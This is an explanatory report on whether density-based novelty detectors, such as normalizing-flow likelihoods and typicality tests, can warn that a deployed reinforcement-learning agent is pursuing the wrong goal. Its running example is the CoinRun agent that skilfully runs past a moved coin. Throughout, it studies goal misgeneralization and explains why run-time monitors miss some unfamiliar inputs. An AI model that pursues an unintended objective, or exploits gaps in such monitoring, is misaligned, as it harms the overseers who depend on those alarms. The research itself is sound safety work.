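# Can density-based novelty detection warn before a deployed agent pursues the wrong goal?

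## What is the failure, and how would a density score warn of it?

Density-based novelty detection checks whether a machine-learning system has met something unlike its training data. An engineer fits a statistical model to the training data, uses it to compute how probable each new input is, and has the system raise an alarm when an input is improbable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews such detectors as run-time monitors for vehicles, robots and other machines that can hurt people. Safety claims about these machines hold only within the operating conditions their designers specified, and a monitor is supposed to flag the moment the machine leaves those conditions.

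This report concerns agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts an agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward. Training produces a policy, the learned rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it observes. A policy that earned high reward in training can still go wrong after a distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets in use. Inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and inputs drawn from the same distribution are called in-distribution. After a shift, the agent often just stops functioning, but sometimes it skilfully pursues something its designers never wanted. Whether a novelty alarm can warn of this second failure is a harder question than whether it can detect a broken camera.

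### The coin and the wall

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. In the version introduced by *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the character starts at the far left and must pass obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. The coin gives the only reward, and a level ends after at most 1,000 time steps. The game builds each level from a seed number, so researchers can keep generating new ones.

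Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. The agent's only input was the pixels on the screen. They then tested it on new levels, with the coin moved to a random place that the character could reach. The agent avoided the obstacles as competently as before, but it ran past the coin and finished at the end of the level. It occasionally touched the coin on the way by accident.

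Koch and colleagues define the failure for an agent that is trained on a reward R and deployed where some aspect of the environment has changed. The failure occurs if the agent earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different objective R′. They first named this an objective robustness failure, and later versions of the paper use the now common name, goal misgeneralization. An agent has the objective R′, in this sense, if describing it as pursuing R′ helps to predict what it does, so nobody has to find a goal stored somewhere in the network.

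In a capability failure, which is more familiar, the agent stops acting competently after a shift. The two failures are easy to tell apart in CoinRun. If the character dies or gets stuck, that is a capability failure, and if it misses the coin but reaches the end of the level, it has pursued the wrong goal. For less clear cases, the later version of the paper gives a formal test that compares how probable an agent's path is under two mixtures of policies, one of goal-directed policies and one of simple rules that map each observation to an action. Koch and colleagues tried it on artificial paths in a grid world. A path that headed efficiently for the goal's former location got a probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed, while one that mostly wandered at random got 0.0674. A path to the real goal also got 0.9999, so the test detects competence, but the reward is still needed to determine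 whether the goal was the right one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition never formally specifies how low the reward must fall.

That loose end matters because an agent that runs to the right picks up a lot of coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, retrained the standard agent and ran it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. Their baseline, a script that switches at random between three rightward moves and takes no input from the screen, got the coin in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead plausibly comes from its skill at avoiding death. Their scoring differs from that of the original experiment, so the percentages can't be compared directly between the two. They also show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

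In an ordinary level, an agent that has learned to reach the end wall behaves the same way as one that has learned to move right. To tell which this agent had learned, Koch and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through it. They also examined the critic, a second network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. If the critic's estimates don't depend on the coin, monitoring them will not reveal a misplaced coin, and the warning has to come from a separate model.

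An easy fix for this particular case is to vary the coin's position during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the experiment and reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level goes on to fetch coins placed anywhere. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed at random 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of the time, and the goal failures became rarer as that percentage rose. But someone has to think of varying the coin's position. A novelty detector is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to list in advance what might change.

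The problem matters beyond platform games. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it particularly pressing for frontier AI systems, which developers train in several stages, some of them with reinforcement learning. Koch and colleagues argue that wrong goals are more worrying than incompetence because an incapable agent can cause accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong objective can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

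### A corrupted picture

The same game also shows the capability failure. In the slides for their conference talk on *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues leave the coin alone and corrupt the agent's view by changing the contrast, and the agent's skills do not transfer.

Hodge and colleagues classify changes in contrast and brightness as covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input stays the same. Their example is a vision system that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. A contrast change is close to the easiest case for a detector, because it alters pixels all over the picture from the first frame. Moving the coin also counts as "out-of-distribution" but disturbs the input far less, because it alters only a small patch in some of the frames, and the coin, the floor and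 the monsters look exactly as they did in training.

### Bishop's proposal

Christopher Bishop proposed a density-based alarm for neural networks in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Companies were reluctant to rely on them because nobody could show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and Bishop identified novel input data as an important potential source of errors. He tested a numerical measure of novelty on a system that monitored the flow of oil in pipelines.

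The proposal needs a generative model, which is a model fitted to data so that it can produce similar data and, in the kinds used for this purpose, score how probable an input is. Call the model's density p(x). Fitting means adjusting the model's parameters until the average of log p(x) over the training inputs is as high as possible. Each new input x then receives a novelty score:

s(x) = −log p(x)

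The system raises an alarm when the novelty score s(x) exceeds a threshold t. The input's likelihood score is log p(x), so a low likelihood score means a high novelty score.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, restate the intuition that where the density is low, the network probably had too few examples to learn a reliable response, so the system should decline to answer. This argument about capability links novelty to unreliable outputs, but the CoinRun agent pursues the wrong goal reliably. Applying the scheme to goal misgeneralization therefore requires a further argument that the situations which expose a wrong goal are also improbable.

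The designer sets the threshold t using familiar data. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) describe choosing t so that the accepted region holds a chosen share of the probability, such as 95%. In practice, the designer can score a batch of familiar inputs and set t at the 95th percentile of the scores. The batch should be data that the model did not train on. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) hold out such data because a generative model can overfit its training set. The training scores then look too good, and a threshold based on them is too strict for ordinary new inputs.

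*Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (2026) uses a variant that converts each score to a p-value. If k of n held-out scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is (1 + k)/(n + 1). For example, if 4 of 999 held-out frames score at least as high as the new frame, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The paper's score is a flow-based measure of distance rather than a density, but the formula works with any score.

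A density score has to be compared with the scores of familiar inputs because a density is not a probability. It gives a probability only when integrated over a region, and at a single point it can be larger than 1. We therefore can't interpret a log-density of −3,000 for a video frame without knowing whether ordinary frames from the game score about −2,500 or about −3,500.

### Where the density comes from

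For a picture with thousands of pixel values, p(x) is hard to write down. A normalizing flow gets around this by mapping data invertibly to simple noise. *Normalizing Flows* (2019), a review of the method, gives the rule for the density of an input: map it back to the noise, take the density there, and multiply by the change in volume that the mapping causes. With f for the map from data to noise, q for the density of the noise and J(x) for the matrix of derivatives of f at x, the formula is

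log p(x) = log q(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

In one dimension, the determinant is the slope of f. For example, a sensor's familiar readings might follow a bell curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. The flow f(x) = (x − 10)/2 turns those readings into standard Gaussian noise, and its slope is 1/2 everywhere. A reading of 10 maps to 0, where the noise has density 0.399. Multiplying by 1/2 gives p(10) ≈ 0.199 and a novelty score of 1.61 (in natural logarithms). The factor of 1/2 is needed because f squeezes the readings into half their original width; without it the probabilities would add up to 2. A reading of 16 maps to 3, where the noise density is 0.0044, so p(16) ≈ 0.0022 and the score is 6.11. A threshold of 3.53 accepts 95% of familiar readings, so readings below about 6.1 or above about 13.9 set off the alarm.

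In a real flow, f is a stack of neural-network layers designed so that the determinant takes little compute. Nalisnick and colleagues describe the usual building block, the affine coupling layer. It copies half of the input unchanged and feeds that half to networks that compute how to scale and shift the other half. The layer's log-determinant is the sum of the log scaling factors.

Other generative models yield likelihoods too, with varying exactness:

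- An autoregressive model predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and the product of those predictions is an exact likelihood.
- A variational autoencoder (VAE) explains each input through hidden variables and yields a lower bound on log p(x). As *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) derives, the bound equals the true log-likelihood minus a term for the mismatch between the model's approximate guess about the hidden variables and the correct one.
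- A diffusion model learns to remove noise step by step, and summing one term per step gives a similar bound.

The approximations can make the score misleading or slow to compute. The mismatch in a VAE can differ from input to input, so a common input may score badly because the approximation is poor there. For a diffusion model, the full sum runs over about 1,000 steps, which is slow for a monitor that has to keep up with an agent. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (Tumay, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a subsample of steps instead, for example 20 to 50. It scores the agent's action together with the state that follows it. The designer chooses what x represents, and it need not be a single camera image.

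### How good is an alarm?

The false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that score above the threshold, and the detection rate is the share of novel inputs that do. Raising the threshold lowers both. For agents, the false alarm rate has to be very low because they receive inputs so quickly. At a rate of 1% per frame, a CoinRun level that runs for the full 1,000 steps produces ten false alarms on average, even if every frame is familiar.

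Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random novel input above a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If four familiar frames score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two novel ones score 3.5 and 5, the novel frame scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.875. The AUROC can also fall below 0.5, because generative models sometimes assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to their training data.

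A detector can have a good AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. If one familiar frame in ten is odd enough to outscore every novel frame, and the other nine score below all the novel frames, the AUROC is 0.9. But any threshold that keeps the false alarm rate at 5% is higher than every novel frame's score, so the detector catches none of them.

### From a novel input to a warning in time

Density-based novelty detection can guard against goal misgeneralization only if three conditions hold. They concern distinguishing situations, in which the intended goal and the learned goal call for different behaviour. For example, when the coin is behind the character, the agent has to turn left to fetch it, but its habit is to go right.

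First, the shift that produces the distinguishing situation must be improbable under the model of the training data. CoinRun looks promising here, since the coin never lay in the middle of a level during training, but that is a result of how the experimenters built the test. The definition of goal misgeneralization requires that R and R′ lead to different behaviour after the shift, but not that the inputs look strange.

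The score must then register the shift. Scores vary even among familiar frames, because some have more monsters or busier backgrounds than others, and the threshold sits near the top of that range. A misplaced coin has to push its frame's score over the threshold. If it adds less to the score than an extra monster or two would, the alarm won't go off, even if a human viewer is certain that the coin is in the wrong place.

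Finally, the alarm must come early enough for a person or a backup system to step in before the harmful act. Moving the coin in CoinRun produces two kinds of frame that were rare in training. One shows a coin in the middle of the level, while the character can still reach it. The other shows the end wall with no coin beside it. Any AUROC calculation would count an alarm on the second kind as a correct detection, even though the agent would already have left the coin behind.

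## Why do generative models rate some unfamiliar inputs as more likely than their training data?

Bishop's scheme works only if unfamiliar inputs receive low likelihood scores. Nalisnick and colleagues tested that assumption in the 2018 paper that restated his argument, and found that flows, autoregressive models and VAEs all assigned higher likelihood to some unfamiliar datasets than to their own training data.

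### How large the reversal is

The main experiment used Glow, a normalizing flow built from affine coupling layers. One copy was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and then assigned likelihoods to images from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Images in both sets have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Another copy was trained on FashionMNIST, a set of 784-pixel grey pictures of clothing, and then assigned likelihoods to the handwritten digits of MNIST.

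The table gives the average scores in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of values in the image. A lower score means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Held-out images of the same kind | Unfamiliar dataset | Blank image | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 0.589 | 15.773 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 0.339 | 8.686 |

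The house numbers scored 1.075 bits per dimension lower than the held-out photographs. Over 3,072 dimensions, that is about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats (the units of a natural logarithm). The gap for the digits is about 610 nats. The model assigned even higher likelihood to blank images and very low likelihood to random noise, so this detector would flag a screen of static but miss a blank grey one.

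The histograms show the whole set of house numbers shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few outliers don't explain the higher average. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, repeated the comparison with Glow and got an AUROC of 0.055 for CIFAR-10 photographs against SVHN house numbers. This means a random house number gets a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 photograph about 94 times in 100. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, the AUROC was 0.133.

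Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with other training sets. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, gave SVHN a higher likelihood than the portraits. One trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, rated SVHN much more likely than its training data, and CIFAR-10 modestly more likely. SVHN scored higher than CIFAR-10 throughout training, so training longer didn't help. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows left the gap almost unchanged.

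The failure does not occur in reverse, though. A flow trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 photographs a low likelihood, and Kirichenko and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.991 for that pairing. Not every unfamiliar dataset scores high, either. Their CIFAR-10 flow was close to chance on CelebA (0.529), and their FashionMNIST flow did reasonably well on pictures of letters (0.802).

### Narrow data inside wide data

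The same reversal appears in a model simple enough to work out by hand. Take a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, which produces 3,072 independent numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its log-density is

log p(x) = −(3,072/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared values. The first term is always −2,823. For the model's own samples, each squared value averages 1, so the second term averages −1,536 and the total is −4,359. Now score data with half the spread. Each squared value averages 0.25, the second term averages −384, and the total is −3,207.

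The narrower data therefore score 1,152 nats higher on average than the model's own samples. The samples' scores have a standard deviation of only about 39 nats, so practically none of them scores as high as the narrower data. If we instead fit the model to the narrower data, the wider data score 4,608 nats lower than the narrower data, and the detector works perfectly. An input of all zeros has the highest density under the original model, although the model would practically never produce one. Typicality tests are based on this observation.

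Nalisnick and colleagues argue that SVHN is roughly like the narrow Gaussian and CIFAR-10 like the wide one. They first suspected that the flow's volume term, log |det J(x)|, caused SVHN's higher likelihood. When they split the likelihood into its two parts, SVHN scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 on the noise density but much higher on the volume term. So they built a version of Glow whose coupling layers shift values without scaling them, which makes the volume change the same for every input, but SVHN still received the higher likelihood.

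They then approximated the log-density by a quadratic curve around a point x₀, on the assumption that both datasets have x₀ as their mean. The average score of the new data minus that of the training data is then approximately

½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_new − Σ_train)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of each dataset around x₀, ∇² log p is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. Near a peak the second derivatives are negative, so data with a smaller variance score higher. In the Gaussian example, each of the 3,072 directions has a second derivative of −1 and a variance difference of −0.75, so the formula gives exactly 1,152.

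For the constant-volume Glow, the difference becomes a positive multiple of

12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in the three colour channels, and each α depends on the flow's learned weights. Because the α terms are squared, training can't change the sign, at least within the approximation. The analysis also predicts that greying an image, which moves its pixel values towards the middle of the range, will raise its likelihood, and it did for both datasets.

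The approximation is crude, as the paper states, and covers only flows with a constant volume change. In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) object that it assumes the noise density and the volume term are consistent across datasets, when both differ considerably in trained flows. The final formula also uses only the variance of individual pixels and leaves out the relationships between neighbouring pixels.

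### Predictable pixels

Those relations between neighbours are central to Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation. A coupling layer raises the likelihood when it scales pixels up, but scaling also magnifies whatever remains of a pixel's value after the shift, and large values have a low density under the Gaussian noise. The likelihood is therefore highest when the shift cancels the pixel almost exactly, which requires the layer to accurately predict the pixels it transforms (the hidden ones) from those it copies (the visible ones). If the typical error falls from 10 grey levels to 1, the layer can use a scale factor ten times larger, which adds log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats to the log-likelihood for every pixel it transforms.

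In the usual design, the hidden and visible pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern. This makes the hidden pixels easy to predict, because a pixel surrounded by black is nearly always black, whether the picture shows a shirt or a handwritten seven. A flow trained only on images of clothing easily predicted the hidden pixels of digits.

To prevent a flow from predicting pixels from their neighbours, researchers trained one whose layers had to predict the bottom half of an image from the top half, or the reverse. The first layer did poorly, but later layers reproduced the hidden half of a digit almost perfectly, even though the flow had never seen a digit and should not have been able to do this. They succeeded because an earlier layer encodes information about one half of the image in the other half and the next layer decodes it, a method that works on any image.

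They also tried to block both shortcuts by adding a narrow bottleneck to the prediction networks. When the bottleneck was tight enough, the flow trained on clothing correctly gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing. On CelebA the ranking improved, but house numbers still received a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

Flows are expressive enough to tell these datasets apart. When the researchers trained one to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA, it separated the two cleanly. But it still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, so this remedy helps mainly with novelties that someone has listed in advance. The researchers also prove that maximum-likelihood training alone doesn't determine the likelihood of inputs outside the training set. For any bounded density and any finite training set, there is another density that agrees with it on every training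 input and is arbitrarily high on any other finite set of inputs. The architecture determines which of these densities the training finds.

If flows behave the same way on game screens, they may not flag a misplaced or missing coin in CoinRun. A flow could use neighbouring pixels to predict a misplaced coin just as well as a coin in its usual place. A frame with no coin has one fewer object to predict, so its likelihood may even go up.

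### Divergence and entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the reversal without any appeal to architecture. Suppose a model P_θ scores inputs y that come from a distribution Q. The average log-likelihood is

E[log p_θ(y)] = −D_KL(Q ‖ P_θ) − H[Q]

The first term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model matches Q and grows as they differ more. The second contains the entropy of Q, which measures how unpredictable its samples are. A novelty detector should respond to the divergence, but the score combines both terms, so a dataset with low entropy can get a high score even if the model fits it badly.

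For the half-spread Gaussian, halving the spread lowers the entropy by 2,129 nats, which raises the average log-likelihood by the same amount. The mismatch with the model lowers the log-likelihood by 977 nats, leaving the 1,152-nat advantage found earlier. The model in this example already matches the training distribution exactly, so better training could not remove this advantage.

Two sets of scores can overlap heavily even when their averages differ, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also bound the probability that a random novel input outscores a random familiar one. If novel inputs score higher by μ on average, and σ² is the sum of the variances of the two sets of scores, this probability is at least 1 − σ²/μ². For the Gaussian example, the bound is 1 − 1,632/1,152², or 99.88%.

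They did not measure the two terms on real images, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions, but the figures from Nalisnick and colleagues allow a rough comparison. A Glow trained on SVHN scored held-out SVHN images at 2.057 bits per dimension, and the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 scored them at 2.389, so training on the wrong dataset added only about 0.33 bits. The CIFAR-10 model scored CIFAR-10 itself at 3.464. If each model fits its own data about equally well, the entropy of SVHN is about 1.41 bits lower than that of CIFAR-10 (3.464 − 2.057), a difference much larger than the 0.33-bit penalty. The same calculation for digits under the clothing model gives a penalty of 0.57 bits and an entropy difference of 1.70.

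Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, changed the entropy directly by adding slight Gaussian noise to SVHN images before scoring them with flows trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The AUROC rose close to 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01. In another test, they gave the flow only noise, with no image content, and made the noise stronger for images that a separate, pretrained network rated as less similar to the training data. Detection worked about as well as when they added the noise to the actual images.

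### Compressed size

Entropy is a property of a whole dataset, but a monitor has to score one frame at a time. Osada and colleagues measure the complexity of a single image as its length after JPEG2000 compression divided by the number of values in the image. They made simpler versions of CIFAR-10 images by averaging blocks of pixels, and more complex versions by adding noise. They made a second series from random noise averaged over blocks of different sizes, then ran both series through five kinds of flow trained on CIFAR-10.

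In all ten combinations, simpler images landed in denser parts of the noise space (for a Gaussian, closer to the origin). The volume term also rose for simpler images in the three architectures where it can vary. Simplicity therefore raises both parts of the likelihood score, and an experimenter can raise an image's likelihood by smoothing it or lower it by roughening it.

To explain this, they propose the inequality

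(ε²/L²)(1 − P) ≤ C₁ exp(C(x))

C(x) is the image's complexity, and C₁ is a constant. P is the noise distribution's probability of landing within a distance ε of the point the flow maps the image to, and L is an upper limit on how much the flow stretches distances there. As the image gets simpler, the right-hand side shrinks, so eventually P or L must rise. A larger P means a denser region, and a larger L permits a larger volume term. They can derive the inequality for Gaussian data, but for real images they support it with experiments and call it a hypothesis. PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, responded to complexity much as the constant-volume flows did.

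These tests all compare whole datasets or heavily processed images. Osada and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore the harder task of detecting an unfamiliar object in otherwise ordinary images, and a misplaced coin is subtler than an unfamiliar object. Complexity corrections, which adjust the likelihood for compressed size, build on the same relationship.

### How far the explanations agree

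Spread, entropy and compressed size are largely measures of the same thing. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its spread, and Shannon's source coding theorem implies that the average compressed length of a dataset can't fall below its entropy. An explanation based on any one of them is therefore compatible with the other two.

Local pixel correlations instead explain why the penalty for wrong content is so small. A flow that has mostly learned that neighbouring pixels have similar colours fits house numbers nearly as well as photographs, which would explain a penalty of only 0.33 bits. If it had learned what animals and vehicles look like, its divergence on house numbers should be huge, too large for any plausible difference in entropy to offset. The noise experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from the one based on entropy, because pixel noise raises entropy and also ruins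 any prediction from neighbouring pixels.

Researchers disagree about whether the reversal depends on architecture. Osada and colleagues point out that PixelCNN shows it without coupling layers, and conclude that a flow's likelihoods are untrustworthy whatever its design. But the bottleneck experiment swapped the likelihood ranking of clothing and digits without altering either dataset, so the datasets' entropies alone can't have decided the outcome. PixelCNN also predicts pixels from nearby ones, so the local-correlation account plausibly extends to it, although Kirichenko and colleagues studied only flows with coupling layers.

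Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that imperfect fit probably plays a part. If house numbers never occur among the photographs, a perfect model of the photographs would give house numbers a density of zero, and the divergence would be infinite. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021) takes a similar position, attributing most of the problem to estimation error.

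### Tables and state variables

Many agents don't see images. A controller that balances a pole on a cart, for example, receives four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. The closest evidence for such agents comes from tables of measurements. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a flow's plain likelihood score on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a standard anomaly detection benchmark. They trained the flow on half of the normal rows, then used it to score the other half and all the anomalies.

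The flow's AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one of the 47 datasets, yeast, where it was 0.465. Its average was 0.858, higher than that of any of the 13 other detectors compared. The researchers don't count even the yeast result as a reversal, because most of the other detectors also scored below 0.5 on it. Their definition of a reversal is lenient toward the flow. Most of the other detectors must beat it, and the smallest of their winning margins must still be substantial, so one detector with a tiny lead is enough to rule out a reversal. But the conclusion doesn't depend on this definition, since no detector beat the flow by more than 0.167 on any dataset.

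Kirichenko and colleagues had earlier tested a normalizing flow on two tabular datasets from particle physics, with 15 and 50 features. The flow scored familiar data higher than unfamiliar data on average, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.88, but the scores overlapped considerably.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from images to two properties of tables. One is that most of the tables have fewer than 100 features. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the potential size of a reversal grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. They tested this by reducing images to a smaller number of roughly independent components. The AUROC for CIFAR-100 (a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories) against SVHN rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30, which is still worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

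The features in tables are also more weakly correlated than the pixels in images. The researchers estimated each dataset's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary. It was at most 2% of the number of pixel values for four image datasets, and between 39% and 81% of the number of features for four of the tables.

This is encouraging for an agent with few state variables, but the problem can still occur in low dimensions. In four dimensions, scoring inputs by their density under a standard Gaussian gives an AUROC of only 0.104 for detecting data with half the standard deviation. The good results on tables must therefore also depend on where the anomalies lie, presumably outside the usual range of at least some features. For the cart and pole, a fault that throws the cart about would push the variables outside their usual range and set off the alarm,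 but a sensor stuck at its average reading would make the state look more likely than usual. An agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal could likewise keep every variable well inside its normal range.

How a designer feeds the state to the detector also matters. A window of 100 time steps with ten variables each contains 1,000 numbers, and consecutive readings resemble each other much as neighbouring pixels do. Kim and colleagues limit their conclusion to tables with varied features and exclude cases such as raw genomic data, which has thousands of similar and highly correlated measurements. A long window of sensor readings may be more like those cases, or like an image, than like the tables on which the likelihood score did well.

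## Do typicality tests fix the problem?

A typicality test flags an input when its log-density is too far above or below the average for familiar inputs. It might therefore catch the house-number images to which a flow assigned higher density than to its own training photographs.

### Where the samples lie

In a standard Gaussian, the density at distance r from the centre is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so it falls as r increases. But the amount of space at distance r grows as r^(d−1), where d is the number of dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions, going from r = 50 to r = 55 divides the density by about 10^114 and multiplies the space by about 10^127, so samples are far more common at r = 55. The two effects balance near r = √d, which is about 55.4. Nearly all samples lie in a thin shell between r = 53 and r = 58, and practically none lie near the centre, where the density is highest.

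The general version of this shell is the typical set. The entropy H of a distribution is the average of −log p(x) over its own samples. For a small tolerance ε, a sequence of N inputs is typical if

|−(1/N) Σ log p(x_n) − H| ≤ ε

For large enough N, a sequence of N samples meets this condition with probability above 1 − ε. For a single input and a standard Gaussian, the condition becomes ½|d − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε, which describes the shell.

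Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) conjecture that, under a flow trained on CIFAR-10, house numbers are like the centre of a Gaussian. They point out that the flow never generates anything resembling a house number. The half-spread data from the earlier Gaussian example fit this account, because their average score is about 29 standard deviations above the average for the model's own samples. A two-sided test catches nearly all of them, while a plain likelihood score catches none.

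### The test and its results

For a deep generative model, nobody can work out the typical set by hand, so the test estimates it from data:

1. Average −log p(x) over the training set. This gives an estimate Ĥ of the model's entropy.
2. Take familiar inputs that the model did not train on, and draw many batches of M inputs from them with replacement (the bootstrap). For each batch, compute the absolute difference between its average −log p(x) and Ĥ.
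3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these differences.
4. In use, compute the same difference for each new batch of M inputs, and raise the alarm if it exceeds the threshold.

The experiments used 5,000 held-out images and 50 bootstrap batches. Estimating the entropy from training data worked better than estimating it from the model's own samples, although using the samples seems more natural. At M = 25, a Glow model trained on clothing detected all batches of letters with the estimate from training data and none with the estimate from its own samples.

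The table gives the share of unfamiliar batches that set off the alarm. The false alarm rate was between 0 and 5% throughout.

| Model and training set | Unfamiliar dataset | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST letters | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 56% | 100% | 100% |
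| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST letters | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

With 10 or more images per batch, the test mostly corrects the well-known reversals, but its performance depends heavily on the model. With a VAE trained on clothing, it detects letters almost every time from two images, but with a PixelCNN trained on the same clothing, it never flags letters more often than it falsely flags clothing, because the PixelCNN gives both nearly identical likelihoods. A test that also used the gradient of the likelihood detected every batch of 10 letters with the same PixelCNN, so the model did contain information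 that distinguished letters from clothing, but the likelihood alone did not capture it.

The typicality test misses some datasets even with large batches. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches at M = 150, which Nalisnick and colleagues attribute to overlap between the two datasets. Overlap can't explain the test's failure to detect CIFAR-10 photographs when the model was trained on celebrity portraits. The average likelihood of the photographs was closer to the training average than that of new portraits, so any threshold that flagged the photographs would also have flagged the new portraits.

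An ordinary t-test on the likelihoods did about as well as the bootstrap test (44% against 42% for house numbers under the CIFAR-10 model at M = 2). The improvement over Bishop's scheme therefore comes from flagging likelihoods that are too high as well as too low, and from averaging over a batch, which an agent may not be able to supply.

### One frame at a time

A monitor that must judge each frame before the agent acts has a batch size of M = 1. Kirichenko and colleagues treat this as a separate, harder task than judging a batch. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues call it the hardest setting in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022).

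The Gaussian example shows how much harder it is to detect a misplaced object from one frame than from several. Suppose the Gaussian is a perfect model of familiar frames, and a misplaced object doubles the spread of 26 of the 3,072 values. This raises the average novelty score by 39 nats, or one standard deviation. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, a test on a single frame detects the object about 7% of the time. Averaging over M independent frames divides the standard deviation by √M, so detection rises to about 70% at M = 10 and 99% at M = 25.

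An agent does see many frames, but consecutive frames are far from independent. If the scores of any two frames in a window have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² (1/M + (1 − 1/M) ρ)

With ρ = 0.9, averaging 25 frames reduces the standard deviation by only 5%. A designer who bootstrapped the threshold from frames sampled at random across levels would miss this, and the alarm would go off whenever a familiar level had an unusually plain or busy background. Averaging over a window also dilutes short events. If the misplaced coin is on screen for 5 of the 25 frames, its effect on the average is a fifth as large, and the character may have run past it by the time the window fills.

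Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a bound that shows where the difficulty comes from. For familiar data and a batch of s inputs,

P(outside the typical set) × ε² ≤ D_KL² + Var[log q(x)]/s

where q is the model and D_KL is its divergence from the data. A larger batch shrinks the variance term. At s = 1 nothing does, so the tolerance ε has to be wide to keep false alarms down, and a wide tolerance lets more novel inputs through. Their own method, DoSE, works on single inputs. It fits a simple density to several statistics at once (for a flow, the log-likelihood and its two parts) and flags an input whose values are rare among familiar data.

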